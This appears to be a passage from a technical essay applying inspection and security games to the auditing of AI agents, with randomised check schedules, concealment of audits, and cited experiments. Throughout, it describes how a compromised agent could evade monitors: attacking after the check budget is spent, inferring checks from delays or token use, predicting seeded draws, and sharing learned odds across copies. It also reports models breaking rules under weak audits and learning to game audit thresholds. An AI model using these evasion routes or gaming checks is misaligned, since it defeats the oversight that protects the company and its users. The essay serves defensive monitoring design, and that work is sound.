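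A fixed budget per run or per day can therefore leave a period without protection. Suppose the company's reviewers can make 20 checks a day and have used them all by four in the afternoon. A compromised coder that notices this can send its back door at five, and more bad messages after that, however severe the penalty. The theorem does not cover whether a language model would keep count in this way.

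### Hiding the count or drawing each check separately

The company could keep the number of remaining checks secret, or it could drop the fixed number and check each message independently with the same probability. The table compares these policies for ten messages and two checks (an average of two when checks are independent), against an attacker who knows the policy and plans one violation.

| Policy | Attacker's gain, b = 1 | Attacker's gain, b = 9 |
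|---|---|---|
| Two messages picked evenly at random, attacker counts the checks | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Von Stengel's probabilities, attacker counts the checks | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Two messages picked evenly at random, attacker cannot see the checks | 0.60 | 0 (deterred) |
| Each message checked with a 20% chance, whatever the attacker sees | 0.60 | 0 (deterred) |

Choosing the two messages to check uniformly at random is the worst policy against an attacker who counts the checks. The attacker waits until both checks have been used, which happens before the last message in 80% of runs, and then attacks. In the remaining runs it behaves honestly. Because it never risks being caught, the penalty makes no difference.

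Counting is valuable because the attacker can give up. Avenhaus and Krieger also describe a game by Thomas and Nisgav in which a smuggler must cross a strait on one of several nights, and customs officers can patrol on only some of them. This smuggler gains nothing by waiting for the patrols to run out, because if they don't, he must cross on a night when a patrol is certain. For three nights, the smuggler's expected result is the same whether the number of patrols is fixed exactly or only on average.

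Separate draws deter as well as a hidden count and don't depend on secrecy, which is a considerable advantage in a pipeline, where an agent may infer a check from a delay, a reviewer's comment or an order to redo its work. They also work when nobody knows how long the run will be. Von Stengel's formula requires the number of remaining messages, which a compromised coder could change by splitting its work. Von Stengel suggests in his conclusion that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number.

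The drawback, as with the random reserve, is an uneven workload. If each of ten messages has a 20% chance of being checked, 11% of runs have no checks and 3% have five or more. The variation matters less on a larger scale. If a company checks each of 1,000 daily messages with a 2% chance, it needs 20 checks a day on average, and a capacity of 30 is enough on about 99 days out of 100. On the other days, reviewers who stop at 30 would recreate the unprotected period. Holding the remaining selected messages until the next day would be safer.

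### Harm that grows until someone finds it

In Dresher's game, an attack succeeds or fails within one period, but some attacks last longer. A compromised analyst that copies customer records to an outside server does more harm the longer it continues, but a later check can still expose it. The inspector then wants to shorten the delay before detection.

Avenhaus describes a model in which a thorough inspection at the end of each period always finds any violation. The inspector can also make quicker interim inspections. The attacker tries to stay undetected for as long as possible.

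Suppose the company audits its database access every midnight and can add one check in between, which catches any attack under way. If the attacker can see when this check happens, the company should run it at noon. An attack that starts at midnight or just after the check then lasts 12 hours. The company can announce the time, because surprise doesn't help against an attacker who can wait for the check to pass. If the attacker can't see the check, the company should pick a random time between midnight and about 3:10 p.m., with later times more likely. This reduces the expected delay before detection to 24/e hours, or about 8.8 hours.

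When the attacker can see the checks, k interim checks with detection rate d reduce the expected delay to

1 / (1 + kd)

of the period. Three perfect checks, at six in the morning, noon and six in the evening, limit it to six hours. If each check finds only half of the attacks, the expected delay rises to 9.6 hours. The best times also move forward, to 4:48, 9:36 and 14:24, which gives the inspector several chances to find an attack that began at midnight.

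Avenhaus and Krieger extend this to N facilities, only one of which the attacker uses. The expected delay becomes N / (N + kd) of the period. With the company's five agents as the facilities, 20 perfect checks a day give an expected delay of 4.8 hours, and reducing it to one hour would take 115 checks a day. The inspector can announce the times of these checks but must choose the agent at random each time. One of the attacker's best plans is to start either at midnight or right after a check, using the agent the inspector has just checked.

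This is an argument against checking every agent once before returning to any of them. The time-since-audit weight in BRA-Audit prevents long gaps, but it also makes an early return to the same agent less likely. *A sequential Stackelberg game for dynamic inspection problems* (Guzmán, Riffo and colleagues, 2022) studies an inspector who visits a few members of a group one after another and never returns to the same one. The members tell each other who has been visited. Guzmán and colleagues compare an inspector who commits to a sequence at the start with one who chooses each visit based on the earlier ones. By analogy, agents that share a conversation could also learn which of them have already been checked.

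Detecting violations sooner can deter an attacker as well as limit the damage. In *Playing for time* (2005), Avenhaus and Canty model penalties, missed violations and false alarms. They find equilibria in which the inspected party always complies and others in which it always violates. With one perfect interim check and no false alarms, a visible check deters the attacker if the penalty exceeds half of the gain from a full undetected period. If the check is hidden, a penalty of 37% of that gain is enough. False alarms raise the penalty needed in both cases.

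### Harm that cannot be undone

Sometimes a late discovery has no value. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) introduces a critical time, the longest the inspector may take to detect a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger divide the whole period into intervals of this length and count a check as successful only if it finds the violation in the same interval the violation began. If the attacker cannot react to earlier checks and there are no false alarms, the coverage formula for a single kind of message applies to these intervals, and the inspector must check more than a share g / (d(g + L)) of them.

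Their example is a night watchman who guards a museum for 12 hours. A burglary takes 15 minutes, so the shift has 48 intervals. If the burglar's loss when caught is three times the gain and each round always exposes a burglary in progress, the threshold is a quarter of the intervals, or 12 rounds a night.

The number of checks required grows quickly as the critical time gets shorter. With the same payoffs, an agent that needs 15 minutes to copy a database would also require 12 checks in 12 hours, and one that needs only a minute would require 180. When the harm is immediate, as with an email to a stranger, the company has to hold each message until the check is finished. Each message then becomes a separate period, as in Dresher's game.

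## Drawing checks that cannot be predicted

Coverage probabilities set how often the inspector checks each message, and in every run the inspector uses them to draw a list of messages to check. The probabilities can be public, because the inspector chose them on the assumption that the attacker knows them, but the list has to stay secret until the attacker can no longer change the messages. If the software company's coder knows which 61% of runs the company will check, the coder can put its back door in one of the others and never get caught.

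### Laying the messages along a line

A systematic draw gives each message its intended coverage with a fixed number of checks per run, whereas drawing each message separately makes the number vary. Suppose the company can make two checks per run and wants to cover the coder's write 80% of the time, the analyst's write 70% and the planner's instruction 50%. These probabilities add up to 2, so the inspector lays them end to end on a line of length 2, with the coder at 0 to 0.8, the analyst at 0.8 to 1.5 and the planner at 1.5 to 2. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and checks the two messages whose segments contain that number and that number plus 1.

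| Random number | Messages checked | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Coder and analyst | 50% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Coder and planner | 30% |
| 0.8 to 1 | Analyst and planner | 20% |

The coder appears in the first two rows, which add up to 80%, and the other two messages also get their intended coverage. No message gets both checks, because no stretch of the line is longer than 1. The method, called comb sampling, works for any number of messages and checks. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) points out that it uses at most n + 1 different sets of checks for n messages, which makes its patterns easy to learn.

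### When reviewers are not interchangeable

Suppose an engineer can review code and instructions, and a data specialist can review records and code. Each has time for one review per run.

| | Coder's write | Analyst's write | Planner's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Data specialist | 30% | 70% | 0 |

If the reviewers pick messages independently, both pick the coder's write in 15% of runs, and its coverage drops from 80% to 65%. They can avoid this by drawing a complete assignment together, with at most one message per reviewer and one reviewer per message. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, if no row or column of such a table adds up to more than 100%, some random choice among these assignments reproduces every entry. Here, the engineer checks the coder's message and the specialist checks the analyst's in 50% of runs. They check the planner's and the coder's,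 respectively, in 30%, and the planner's and the analyst's in 20%. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) uses the theorem to turn audit probabilities into assignments, which a known algorithm finds in polynomial time.

Other constraints can make a coverage vector impossible. Suppose checking the coder and checking the analyst both require the same test server, the analyst and the planner require the same specialist, and the planner and the coder require the same engineer. Each of these resources is available for one check per run. Coverage of 50% for all three messages respects every limit on average. But any two checks need the same resource, so only one can take place per run, and the three coverages can total at most 100%.

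*Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) gives a condition that rules out this problem. The limits must be sortable into two groups so that, for any two limits in the same group, either they have nothing in common or one contains the other. The reviewers' table meets this condition, with its rows as one group and its columns as the other. The three shared resources don't, because at least two of them must go in the same group, and any two partly overlap. Air marshal schedules and passenger screening don't meet it either. An inspector whose limits fail the condition should therefore calculate coverage from the schedules it can run.

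The inspector may also need each route to get at least one check with a given probability. Suppose the summary, the instruction and the code on one route each have 30% coverage. If the inspector draws each check separately, at least one of the three is checked in 66% of runs. If the inspector never checks two of them in the same run, the figure rises to 90%. *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems* (2022) studies when a single draw can meet such a target on every route of a network at once, a problem that Dahan and colleagues introduced. *Decomposing Probability Marginals Beyond Affine Requirements* (2023) extends the analysis to more general targets.

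Avoiding double checks helps the defender against an outsider whose attack has to travel the whole route. But it also helps a compromised coder, because seeing the summary or the instruction under review reveals that its code won't be checked.

### What one check reveals about the others

A draw can give every message the right chance of being checked and still be predictable. Suppose the coder sends ten messages, each with 20% coverage, and the inspector uses a systematic draw in the order of sending. The two checks then always fall five messages apart. If the third message comes back from review, the coder knows that the eighth will also be checked and that no others will.

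Xu, Jiang and colleagues use a game with four targets and two guards to measure the damage when an attacker can see whether the first target is guarded before choosing where to strike. The defender gains 1 by catching an attack on either of the first two targets and loses 2 by missing one. On the other two targets, it gains 2 by catching an attack and loses 1 by missing one. The best coverage is 2/3 for each of the first two targets and 1/3 for each of the others, which gives the defender an average payoff of 0 if the attacker sees nothing. The table shows the results when the attacker can see the first target. Three of the figures come from the paper, and the maximum-entropy figure follows from its definitions.

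| Draw | Coverage | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Guards on the first two targets or on the last two | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.33 |
| Maximum entropy | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.91 |
| A more even mixture of pairs | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.89 |
| Best draw with any coverage | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −0.33 |

In the first draw, an attacker who sees a guard on the first target can infer that the last two are open. A systematic draw in the listed order does equally badly. The best solution always guards the target the attacker is watching, so the attacker learns nothing. The defender must therefore know which target the attacker is watching, and finding the best solution is NP-hard in general.

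The maximum-entropy draw does not require such knowledge. It spreads probability over the possible sets of checks as evenly as the required coverage allows. The inspector gives each message a weight and picks each set with a probability proportional to the product of its messages' weights. Xu and colleagues show how to find the right weights and draw a set quickly without listing all the sets. They also propose the simpler remedy of shuffling the messages before every systematic draw.

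They tested both methods on checkpoint data from Los Angeles airport and on simulated games with 20 targets and ten guards. The two performed almost identically. Both came close to the calculated optimum in the simulated games when any target might leak, but the optimum was clearly better when only five known targets could leak. For most pipelines, where the inspector can't list everything an agent might notice, shuffling is probably the better choice because it takes only a few lines of code.

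*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no draw removes the leak entirely. If the defender always uses its whole budget, seeing whether one target is protected always reveals something about the others, unless that target's status was certain in advance. In the paper's example, two rangers patrol four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. A mixture of three patrol plans gives every area its intended coverage, but a poacher who watches one particular area in the morning can always identify an unguarded area in the afternoon.

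In the simulations, the attacker watched some areas at the start of a patrol and struck at the end. With nine areas and nine time steps, the maximum-entropy method kept the attacker's payoff close to what it would be with no leak, even when the attacker saw six of the areas at the start. The standard method did steadily worse as the attacker saw more. For air marshals on 100 flights, the standard method used 53 different schedules on average, while the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different schedules in 100,000 draws.

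Xu and colleagues also compared maximum entropy with a strategy designed for one specific leak. The specialised strategy did better when the defender knew exactly which target was leaking, but worse when the defender was unsure or the attacker had planted a false belief about the leak. All these attackers were simulated, in games with random payoffs where anything the attacker learns hurts the defender. The rangers also became harder to predict over time, because their positions depended less and less on where they had started. A list of checks that the inspector fixes at the start of a run does not become harder to predict as the run goes on.

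When there is only one check per run, there is nothing to shuffle. In the earlier example, with coverage of 61% for the coder, 35% for the analyst and 3% for the planner, an attacker expects to gain 3.87. Suppose the attacker can see whether the coder's write is under review before choosing between the analyst and the planner. The analyst is certain to be safe to attack if the write is under review, and the planner is the better target otherwise, so the attacker's expected gain rises to 5.10. To keep it at 3.87, the company has to hide the review or draw each message separately.

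### Whether to publish the odds

The theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues mentioned earlier implies that an inspector often does not need to know whether the attacker has seen its coverage probabilities. Their proof shows that the defender's equilibrium strategies in a security game are the same as in a zero-sum version where the defender only wants to keep the attacker's payoff low. If guards can cover any subset of their assigned group of targets, the best coverage to commit to is one of these strategies, because if a coverage left the attacker with more than the minimum payoff, the defender could gain by better protecting the targets the attacker prefers. The equilibria are also interchangeable, so the defender cannot pick the wrong one.

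The result can fail when a guard has to cover a fixed group. In one of the paper's examples, a single guard protects either the first and second targets or the third and fourth. The defender much prefers an attack on the first target to one on the second. If the defender commits to dividing the guard's time equally between the two pairs, the first target becomes just attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, and the defender gets 9.5 on average. An attacker who cannot see this commitment expects the guard to always protect the first pair, since the other two targets are never worth attacking. In that equilibrium, the attacker strikes the second target and the defender gets −2.

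In simulations with a single attack, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings, and the best commitment generally failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of them. It failed much more often with two or three simultaneous attacks. One reason is that some attacks do great harm even when a guard is present. Hidden protection achieves little against these attacks, though visible protection may steer the attacker elsewhere. An analyst that can email customer data to a stranger is a similar case if the check comes after the email has been sent.

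Even where the theorem holds, publishing the coverage can help the defender, because an attacker who believes the announcement may decide to behave, as in the payoff table at the start. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason an attacker would believe it: a defender who has to act every day can build a reputation for following particular odds.

Guo, An and colleagues (2017) make a case for secrecy in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*. A police station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. Two of its districts are worth 12 each to an attacker, and a third is worth 2. On days with two patrols, if the police reveal both, they have to divide them among all three districts and lose 1.5 on average. If they hide one, the attacker still aims at the two valuable districts, which are both fully protected,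 and the police lose nothing. On days with one patrol, they lose 6 either way.

Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, this kind of secrecy is never worse for the defender than full disclosure. In other games, full disclosure can be better. For example, if the police gain 8 by catching someone in the third district, revealing both patrols draws the attacker there and earns the police 0.5, compared with 0 under secrecy. In a pipeline, the number of checks available that day corresponds to the hidden patrol, and the company can keep that number secret even if it publishes its general policy.

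Kim and colleagues defend the assumption of an observant attacker as conservative. They note that people who supply training data can often learn which samples or contributors tend to get a second look, and that even a small leak is enough to exploit a fixed pattern. This is a good reason to calculate coverage as if it were public, whatever the company reveals. Publishing the coverage helps the company most when attackers have something to lose and are likely to read it.

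### Keeping the draw secret and proving it later

Standard security games assume that the attacker cannot see the draw. A company has to make that true through ordinary computer security.

The random numbers must be hard to guess. Many programs use a generator that computes its whole sequence from one starting value, called a seed. If the seed is the time of day in seconds, it has only 86,400 possible values, and an attacker who knows the program can try them all. At 20% coverage, an attacker who sees which of about two dozen messages were checked could usually identify the seed and predict the remaining checks. The company should use a cryptographic generator with a long secret key and store the key where no agent can read it. An attacker who controls the monitoring system could still read the key.

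The pipeline should also finalize each message before it computes the draw, which it can do by storing the message's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. A systematic draw with shuffling needs the whole batch first, so the company must either hold messages until the batch is complete or check them after they have been passed on. Separate draws suit a continuous stream better, because the program can decide whether to check each message as it arrives.

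If a check takes four seconds and only checked messages arrive four seconds late, agents can tell which messages were checked. The company can delay every message equally, or let work continue while the reviewer examines a copy. The second option is faster, but the reviewer can't block a bad message before it arrives. An agent could also detect a check by seeing its own token allowance shrink afterward, so the company should count the tokens used by checks separately. Requests to redo work are harder to disguise, though holding back comments on minor faults until the end of a run would hide some of them.

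Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the inspector followed its policy. A manager could skip an inconvenient check and blame chance. The company can prevent this in three steps:

1. Before the run, it publishes the coverage probabilities and the hash of a new secret key.
2. After each message is final, a program combines the key with the message's serial number to produce a number between 0 and 1. The inspector checks the message if this number is below its coverage.
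3. After the run, the company reveals the key. Anyone with the list of messages can confirm that the key matches the published hash and recompute every draw.

A dishonest company could still try many keys in advance and publish the hash of one that leaves certain messages unchecked. To rule this out, the program can also mix in a random number that an outside service publishes after the company has committed to its key. The agents can safely see that number, because they cannot compute the draw without the key. The record would then show that the company selected the right messages, but not how carefully anyone read them.

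This gives outsiders a version of von Stengel's roulette wheel whose odds they can verify. It also lets them detect an unannounced cut in the checking rate, but only after the run.

### A randomised audit scheduler for AI agents

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes a system for managing personal AI assistants that work for the same user over long periods. The system gives an assistant more computing resources and wider permissions when checks confirm its results. An audit scheduler selects the kinds of check that detect the most for the budget, then randomises which claims are checked, because "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent". This is somewhat too strong, since a predictable check still protects the claim it covers, though it does not protect the others.

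Su tested the system in a simulation with 20 repetitions of 3,000 tasks. With a fixed prompt and no checks, 33.3% of claimed successes were false. The full system reduced this to 11.5%, and a simpler scheme that checked every task and gave a bonus for confirmed results reduced it to 14.8%.

These figures provide little evidence about randomisation, because the simulated assistant does not try to predict audits. A formula makes it attempt fewer false claims as checking gets stricter, from 82% of opportunities without checks to 27% under standard checks on the easiest tasks to verify. Another formula sets the chance that an audit catches a false claim. The simulation therefore assumes that checks deter false claims, which a test of the scheduler would have to show. Su also removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed, but did not replace the random audits with predictable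 ones.

The paper's experiment with real language models compared motivational prompts with changes in the agent's resources, using 240 runs on two models. Prompts about incentives had no detectable effect on success, while extra resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. To test the scheduler, Su would have to give a real model an incentive to make false claims, let it see past audits, and compare a fixed schedule with a random one at the same coverage.

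## How attackers learn and adapt

Su's simulated assistant reacted to checks according to a formula, but a real attacker may know the checking policy, work it out by trial and error, or ignore it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of instructions hidden in web pages and documents, distinguishes these three types. A static attacker plants prewritten text and never revises it. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. An iterative-adaptive attacker revises each attempt after seeing how the agent responds. Static attacks almost never worked on agents that He and colleagues had trained to ignore hidden instructions, but attackers who revised their text still succeeded in up to 10% of cases on one benchmark.

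Most inspection games assume an attacker who knows the odds, while most tests on AI agents use one who never reacts.

| What the attacker knows | Where this assumption appears |
|---|---|
| The coverage, from the start | Inspector leadership, ORIGAMI, GRANDE |
| Both sides' payoffs, from which it works out the coverage | Equilibrium without commitment |
| The policy and every check so far | Dresher's game, von Stengel's solution |
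| Only its own past results | Rauhut and Junker's simulated players |
| Nothing, or it does not react | Tests of BRA-Audit, MAS-Shield and Proxy Confidence |

In a zero-sum game, coverage calculated for an informed attacker also limits what an attacker who is still learning the odds can gain. But it may not deter that attacker, as the first payoff table showed.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose coverage is 10% and the detection rate is 50%, so the inspector catches any one bad message 5% of the time. If the draws and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one catch in n attempts is

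1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one catch | Average successes if a catch ends the series | Average successes if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 14 | 51% | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| 50 | 92% | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 18.9 | 95 |

After 14 attempts, the inspector has probably caught one. If a catch only blocks that message, the other 13 still get through. If a catch ends the series, the attacker averages at most 19 successes, however many attempts it planned. Ending the series helps against an attack that needs many steps, such as copying a database in 50 parts, because the attacker would then finish only 8% of the time. It does little against an attack that needs only one success, such as inserting a back door, because the first attempt works 95% of the time.

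Repetition also does not make each attempt less tempting to an attacker that keeps its earlier gains when caught, because it faces the same choice every time. With these odds, it stops only if the loss from being caught is more than 19 times the gain from a success. But if being caught also removes its earlier back doors, the attacker has more to lose after each success. One that would lose nine times the value of a success, plus everything gained so far, would stop after ten successes. It would get that far 60% of the time.

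An outsider who can return under a new name faces no such limit. Even if the inspector catches 90% of attempts, an outsider who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. These odds improve for the inspector only if each catch makes the next attempt harder, for example by revealing a trick that the company can recognise from then on.

The table also assumes that the judge model's errors are independent. If the model always detects half of all tricks and never detects the other half, an attacker who repeats one trick 14 times has only a 39% chance of being caught, and further repetitions can't raise that chance above 50%.

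Many copies of one model can also share the attempts. If 100 copies of the coder each write one back door at the same moment, the inspector will almost certainly catch at least one, but about 95 will get through. If they act one after another and the company suspends every copy at the first catch, an average of 19 will get through. Suspending them all is reasonable because copies with the same weights probably share the fault.

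Copies that share their results also learn the odds of being checked sooner. To estimate a coverage of 10% to within about five percentage points, an attacker needs to know which of roughly 138 messages the inspector checked. A single coder would have to send all of them, but 138 copies with a shared memory could send one each. A developer who trains the next model on records of these runs might pass the same information on to it. This doesn't hurt an inspector who set the coverage on the assumption that attackers would know it, but an inspector who relied on keeping an unguarded arrow secret loses that protection in every pipeline at once.

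### Attackers who make mistakes

The usual equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out. Quantal response, a model that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, lets players make mistakes, but fewer of the expensive ones. If attacking target i has an expected payoff of uᵢ, the attacker chooses it with probability

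e^(λuᵢ) / (sum of e^(λuⱼ) over all targets).

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses among targets uniformly at random, and as λ grows the attacker's behavior approaches a best response. At λ = 0.5, the attacker is 1.65 times as likely to choose a given target as to choose one worth one unit less.

This changes the best coverage most when the attacker and the company value the targets differently. In the earlier example, the attacker values the analyst's write at 10 and the coder's at 6, while the company would lose 6 from the analyst's and 10 from the coder's. Slightly lower coverage of the analyst steered a perfectly rational attacker to the analyst, but an attacker with λ = 0.5 chooses the analyst only 31% of the time.

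| Policy | Coder, analyst and planner coverage | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to an attacker with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the attacker to the analyst | 35%, 60%, 3% | 2.38 | 3.95 |
| Equalise the company's own losses | 61%, 35%, 3% | 3.87 | 3.74 |
| Best against λ = 0.5 | 52%, 48%, 0% | 3.14 | 3.50 |

Steering depends on the attacker noticing a difference of a tenth of a unit, so it is the worst of the three policies against an attacker who misses it.

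Mistakes matter even more for deterrence. In the example with a gain of 1, a loss of 9 and a detection rate of 50%, coverage of 21% was just enough to make attacking unprofitable. If the attacker chooses between attacking and behaving by quantal response with λ = 5, it still attacks 44% of the time at that coverage, because the two options are almost equally good. The inspector then loses about 39 per message. Coverage of about 50% minimizes the inspector's loss, at 0.54 per message, because attacks become rare. This is another reason to set coverage well above the calculated threshold.

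In the subjective-utility variant, the attacker does not multiply probabilities by payoffs. It scores each target by a weighted sum,

w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty,

and this score replaces λuᵢ in the formula. Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices, which lets them describe somebody who reacts to a visible guard more strongly than the expected payoff would justify.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) tested this variant in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, with 547 people who played 11,102 games. Coverage based on the variant did better than MATCH, a rival method that limits the harm from an attacker's mistakes without trying to predict them. Security intelligence experts behaved more rationally than people recruited online, but planning for a perfectly rational attacker still did worse against them. The variant's advantage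 over MATCH was smaller with the experts.

Those models treat an attacker's habits as fixed. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) studied people who attacked repeatedly and argued that the models fail because people change their choices after a success or a failure. They also found that more data from the first rounds does not solve the problem if the attackers have seen only a few kinds of target in those rounds.

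### What language models do when they might be checked

Evidence on how language models respond to inspection odds is thin. The closest experiment is in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

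| Enforcement stated in the prompt | Audit probability at which the fine cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| Audit "unlikely", fine $2,400 | 100% |
| Audit "possible", fine $4,800 | 50% |
| Audit "likely", fine $7,200 | 33% |

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. Adding the "unlikely" audit and the small fine cut compliance to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%. Gemini returned to 100% under the strongest enforcement. With a neutral wording of the rule, the weak penalty cut Kimi K2.5's compliance from 93% to 40% and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 60% to 8%. Okamoto and colleagues compare these drops to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

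Announcing a weak checking policy could therefore be worse than announcing none, at least for a model that would have obeyed a plain rule. Grok's compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt mentioned that another company had paid a fine. A report that another agent had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models.

The experiment cannot show how much the odds alone matter, because the wording of the odds and the size of the fine changed together and no prompt gave a number. Each combination had 25 trials, so the results are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The models also rarely hid what they were doing. In 96% of 6,743 violations, they mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

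Two smaller findings differ on whether models respond to monitoring. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), telling models that somebody was observing their reasoning, with no penalty attached, hardly changed how often they admitted to using a hint. The rate rose from 20.7% to 21.8%. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models reported which factors had influenced their answers, and they more often gave real influences a weight of zero when the chance of an audit depended on the report. The pattern was clearer in the two strongest models after longer play with cumulative feedback. The researchers treat it as a sign of the direction of the effect, not as equilibrium behaviour.

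*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had people and models play the employee in a 150-round inspection game. In each round the employee worked or shirked, and a program that adapted to the employee's choices decided whether to inspect. Some models also played a version in which they first had to predict the program's next move, and the experimenters then gave them the best reply to that prediction.

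| Player | Rounds worked | Rounds in which the player switched | Average payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 46% | 0.545 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 53% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 4% | 0.371 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 70% | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.4% | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 39% | 0.502 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek adapted to the inspector only when the prompt included the prediction step. Without it, they shirked almost all the time, whatever the inspector did. The same model can therefore behave like a static attacker under one prompt and a learning attacker under another, so testing with a single prompt is not enough to determine which kind the inspector faces. GPT-5 adapted without the prediction step. It also earned more than people did at rock-paper-scissors, and it kept that advantage against opponents that reasoned several steps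 ahead.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models in a simpler game where, as in an inspection game, each player's equilibrium odds depend only on the other player's payoffs. Raising a player's own prize for one action should therefore leave that player choosing it 50% of the time. At the highest prize, the models chose the better-paid action in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned first, and people in an older experiment did so 96% of the time. By analogy, a harsher penalty might reduce attacks by language models, as it did with the Leipzig thieves, even where the paradox of penalties predicts no effect. But the models' prizes were hypothetical.

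Foster also told the models to pick one option with a stated probability. When reasoning was on and the odds were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the likelier option, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but six of 960 replies. A monitor told to check 10% of messages might therefore check none. Giving the models a random number generator reduced the average error from 15–19 percentage points to three or less. When the models had to choose their own odds in the game, some ignored the generator, and an opponent who knew their habits could still earn 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium against four of the six. Copies of a model share such habits, so what an attacker learns from one could help against others. The inspector should therefore have an ordinary program choose at random which messages to check.

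Changing the payoffs of a whole regulatory system gave less consistent results. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Mistral Large played the roles of developer, regulator and user. With GPT-4o, a larger reward for catching unsafe developers made regulators enforce the rules more often, but developers complied only some of the time. The two models behaved differently from each other and from the game's predictions. The experiment did not vary the odds of an audit.

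### Learning the odds in training

A model can also learn about checks through training, without being told the odds of one. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on scores from an imperfect reward model. An audit replaced that score with one from two better reward models and subtracted a fine if the first score had been much too high. Wang and colleagues varied the share of answers audited and adjusted the size of the fine to keep the expected fine constant.

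| Share audited | Fine multiplier | Judges preferred the trained model to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, although Becker's theory of crime predicts the same deterrence in the last three rows. This is partly because a rare, very large fine lets a few answers dominate a training update, so the model learns from a noisy signal. Frequent audits also expose the model to more of the better scores, but a test with 5% audits and no fines reached only 68.0%, which suggests that the fines caused most of the effect at that rate.

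The same experiment compared random audits with a rule that audited an answer whenever two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. Both improved the results about equally per audit. Under the fixed rule, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. The difference from the random audits could be chance, but a model that was learning the rule would be expected to produce this pattern. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a training penalty can remove open cheating while concealed cheating survives.

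### When the inspector learns

The inspector can also learn from past attacks, but an attacker can exploit an inspector who always checks the source of the last one. Suppose the company has one check per week and always uses it on the coder or the analyst, whichever sent the last bad message. An attacker who alternates between the two is never caught, while choosing by coin toss would catch half of the attacks on average. Learning algorithms for security games therefore keep some randomness and gradually adjust the odds of checking each agent.

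Theorists measure such algorithms by regret, which is the inspector's total loss minus what it would have lost with the best single coverage vector over the same period. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender that faces a long series of attackers, drawn in any order from a known list of types. If the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, regret over T rounds grows roughly with √T. If it sees only which target was attacked, regret grows roughly with T^(2/3). Average regret per round shrinks towards zero in both cases, but halving it takes four times as many rounds in the first case and eight times as many in the second.

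An inspector with small regret can still suffer large losses, because regret is measured against the best fixed coverage, which may itself let many attacks through. The regret bounds grow with the number of targets and attacker types, and a company that discovers two serious attacks a year will not play enough rounds for the bounds to help. The company also has to notice the attacks. If nobody finds a back door, the inspector learns nothing from it or wrongly concludes that the coder is safe.

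*Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) presents an algorithm that works without a list of attacker types or the payoffs. It does nearly as well as the best fixed coverage would have done against the same sequence of attacks. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds when attackers react to the coverage, because different coverage would have led to different attacks.

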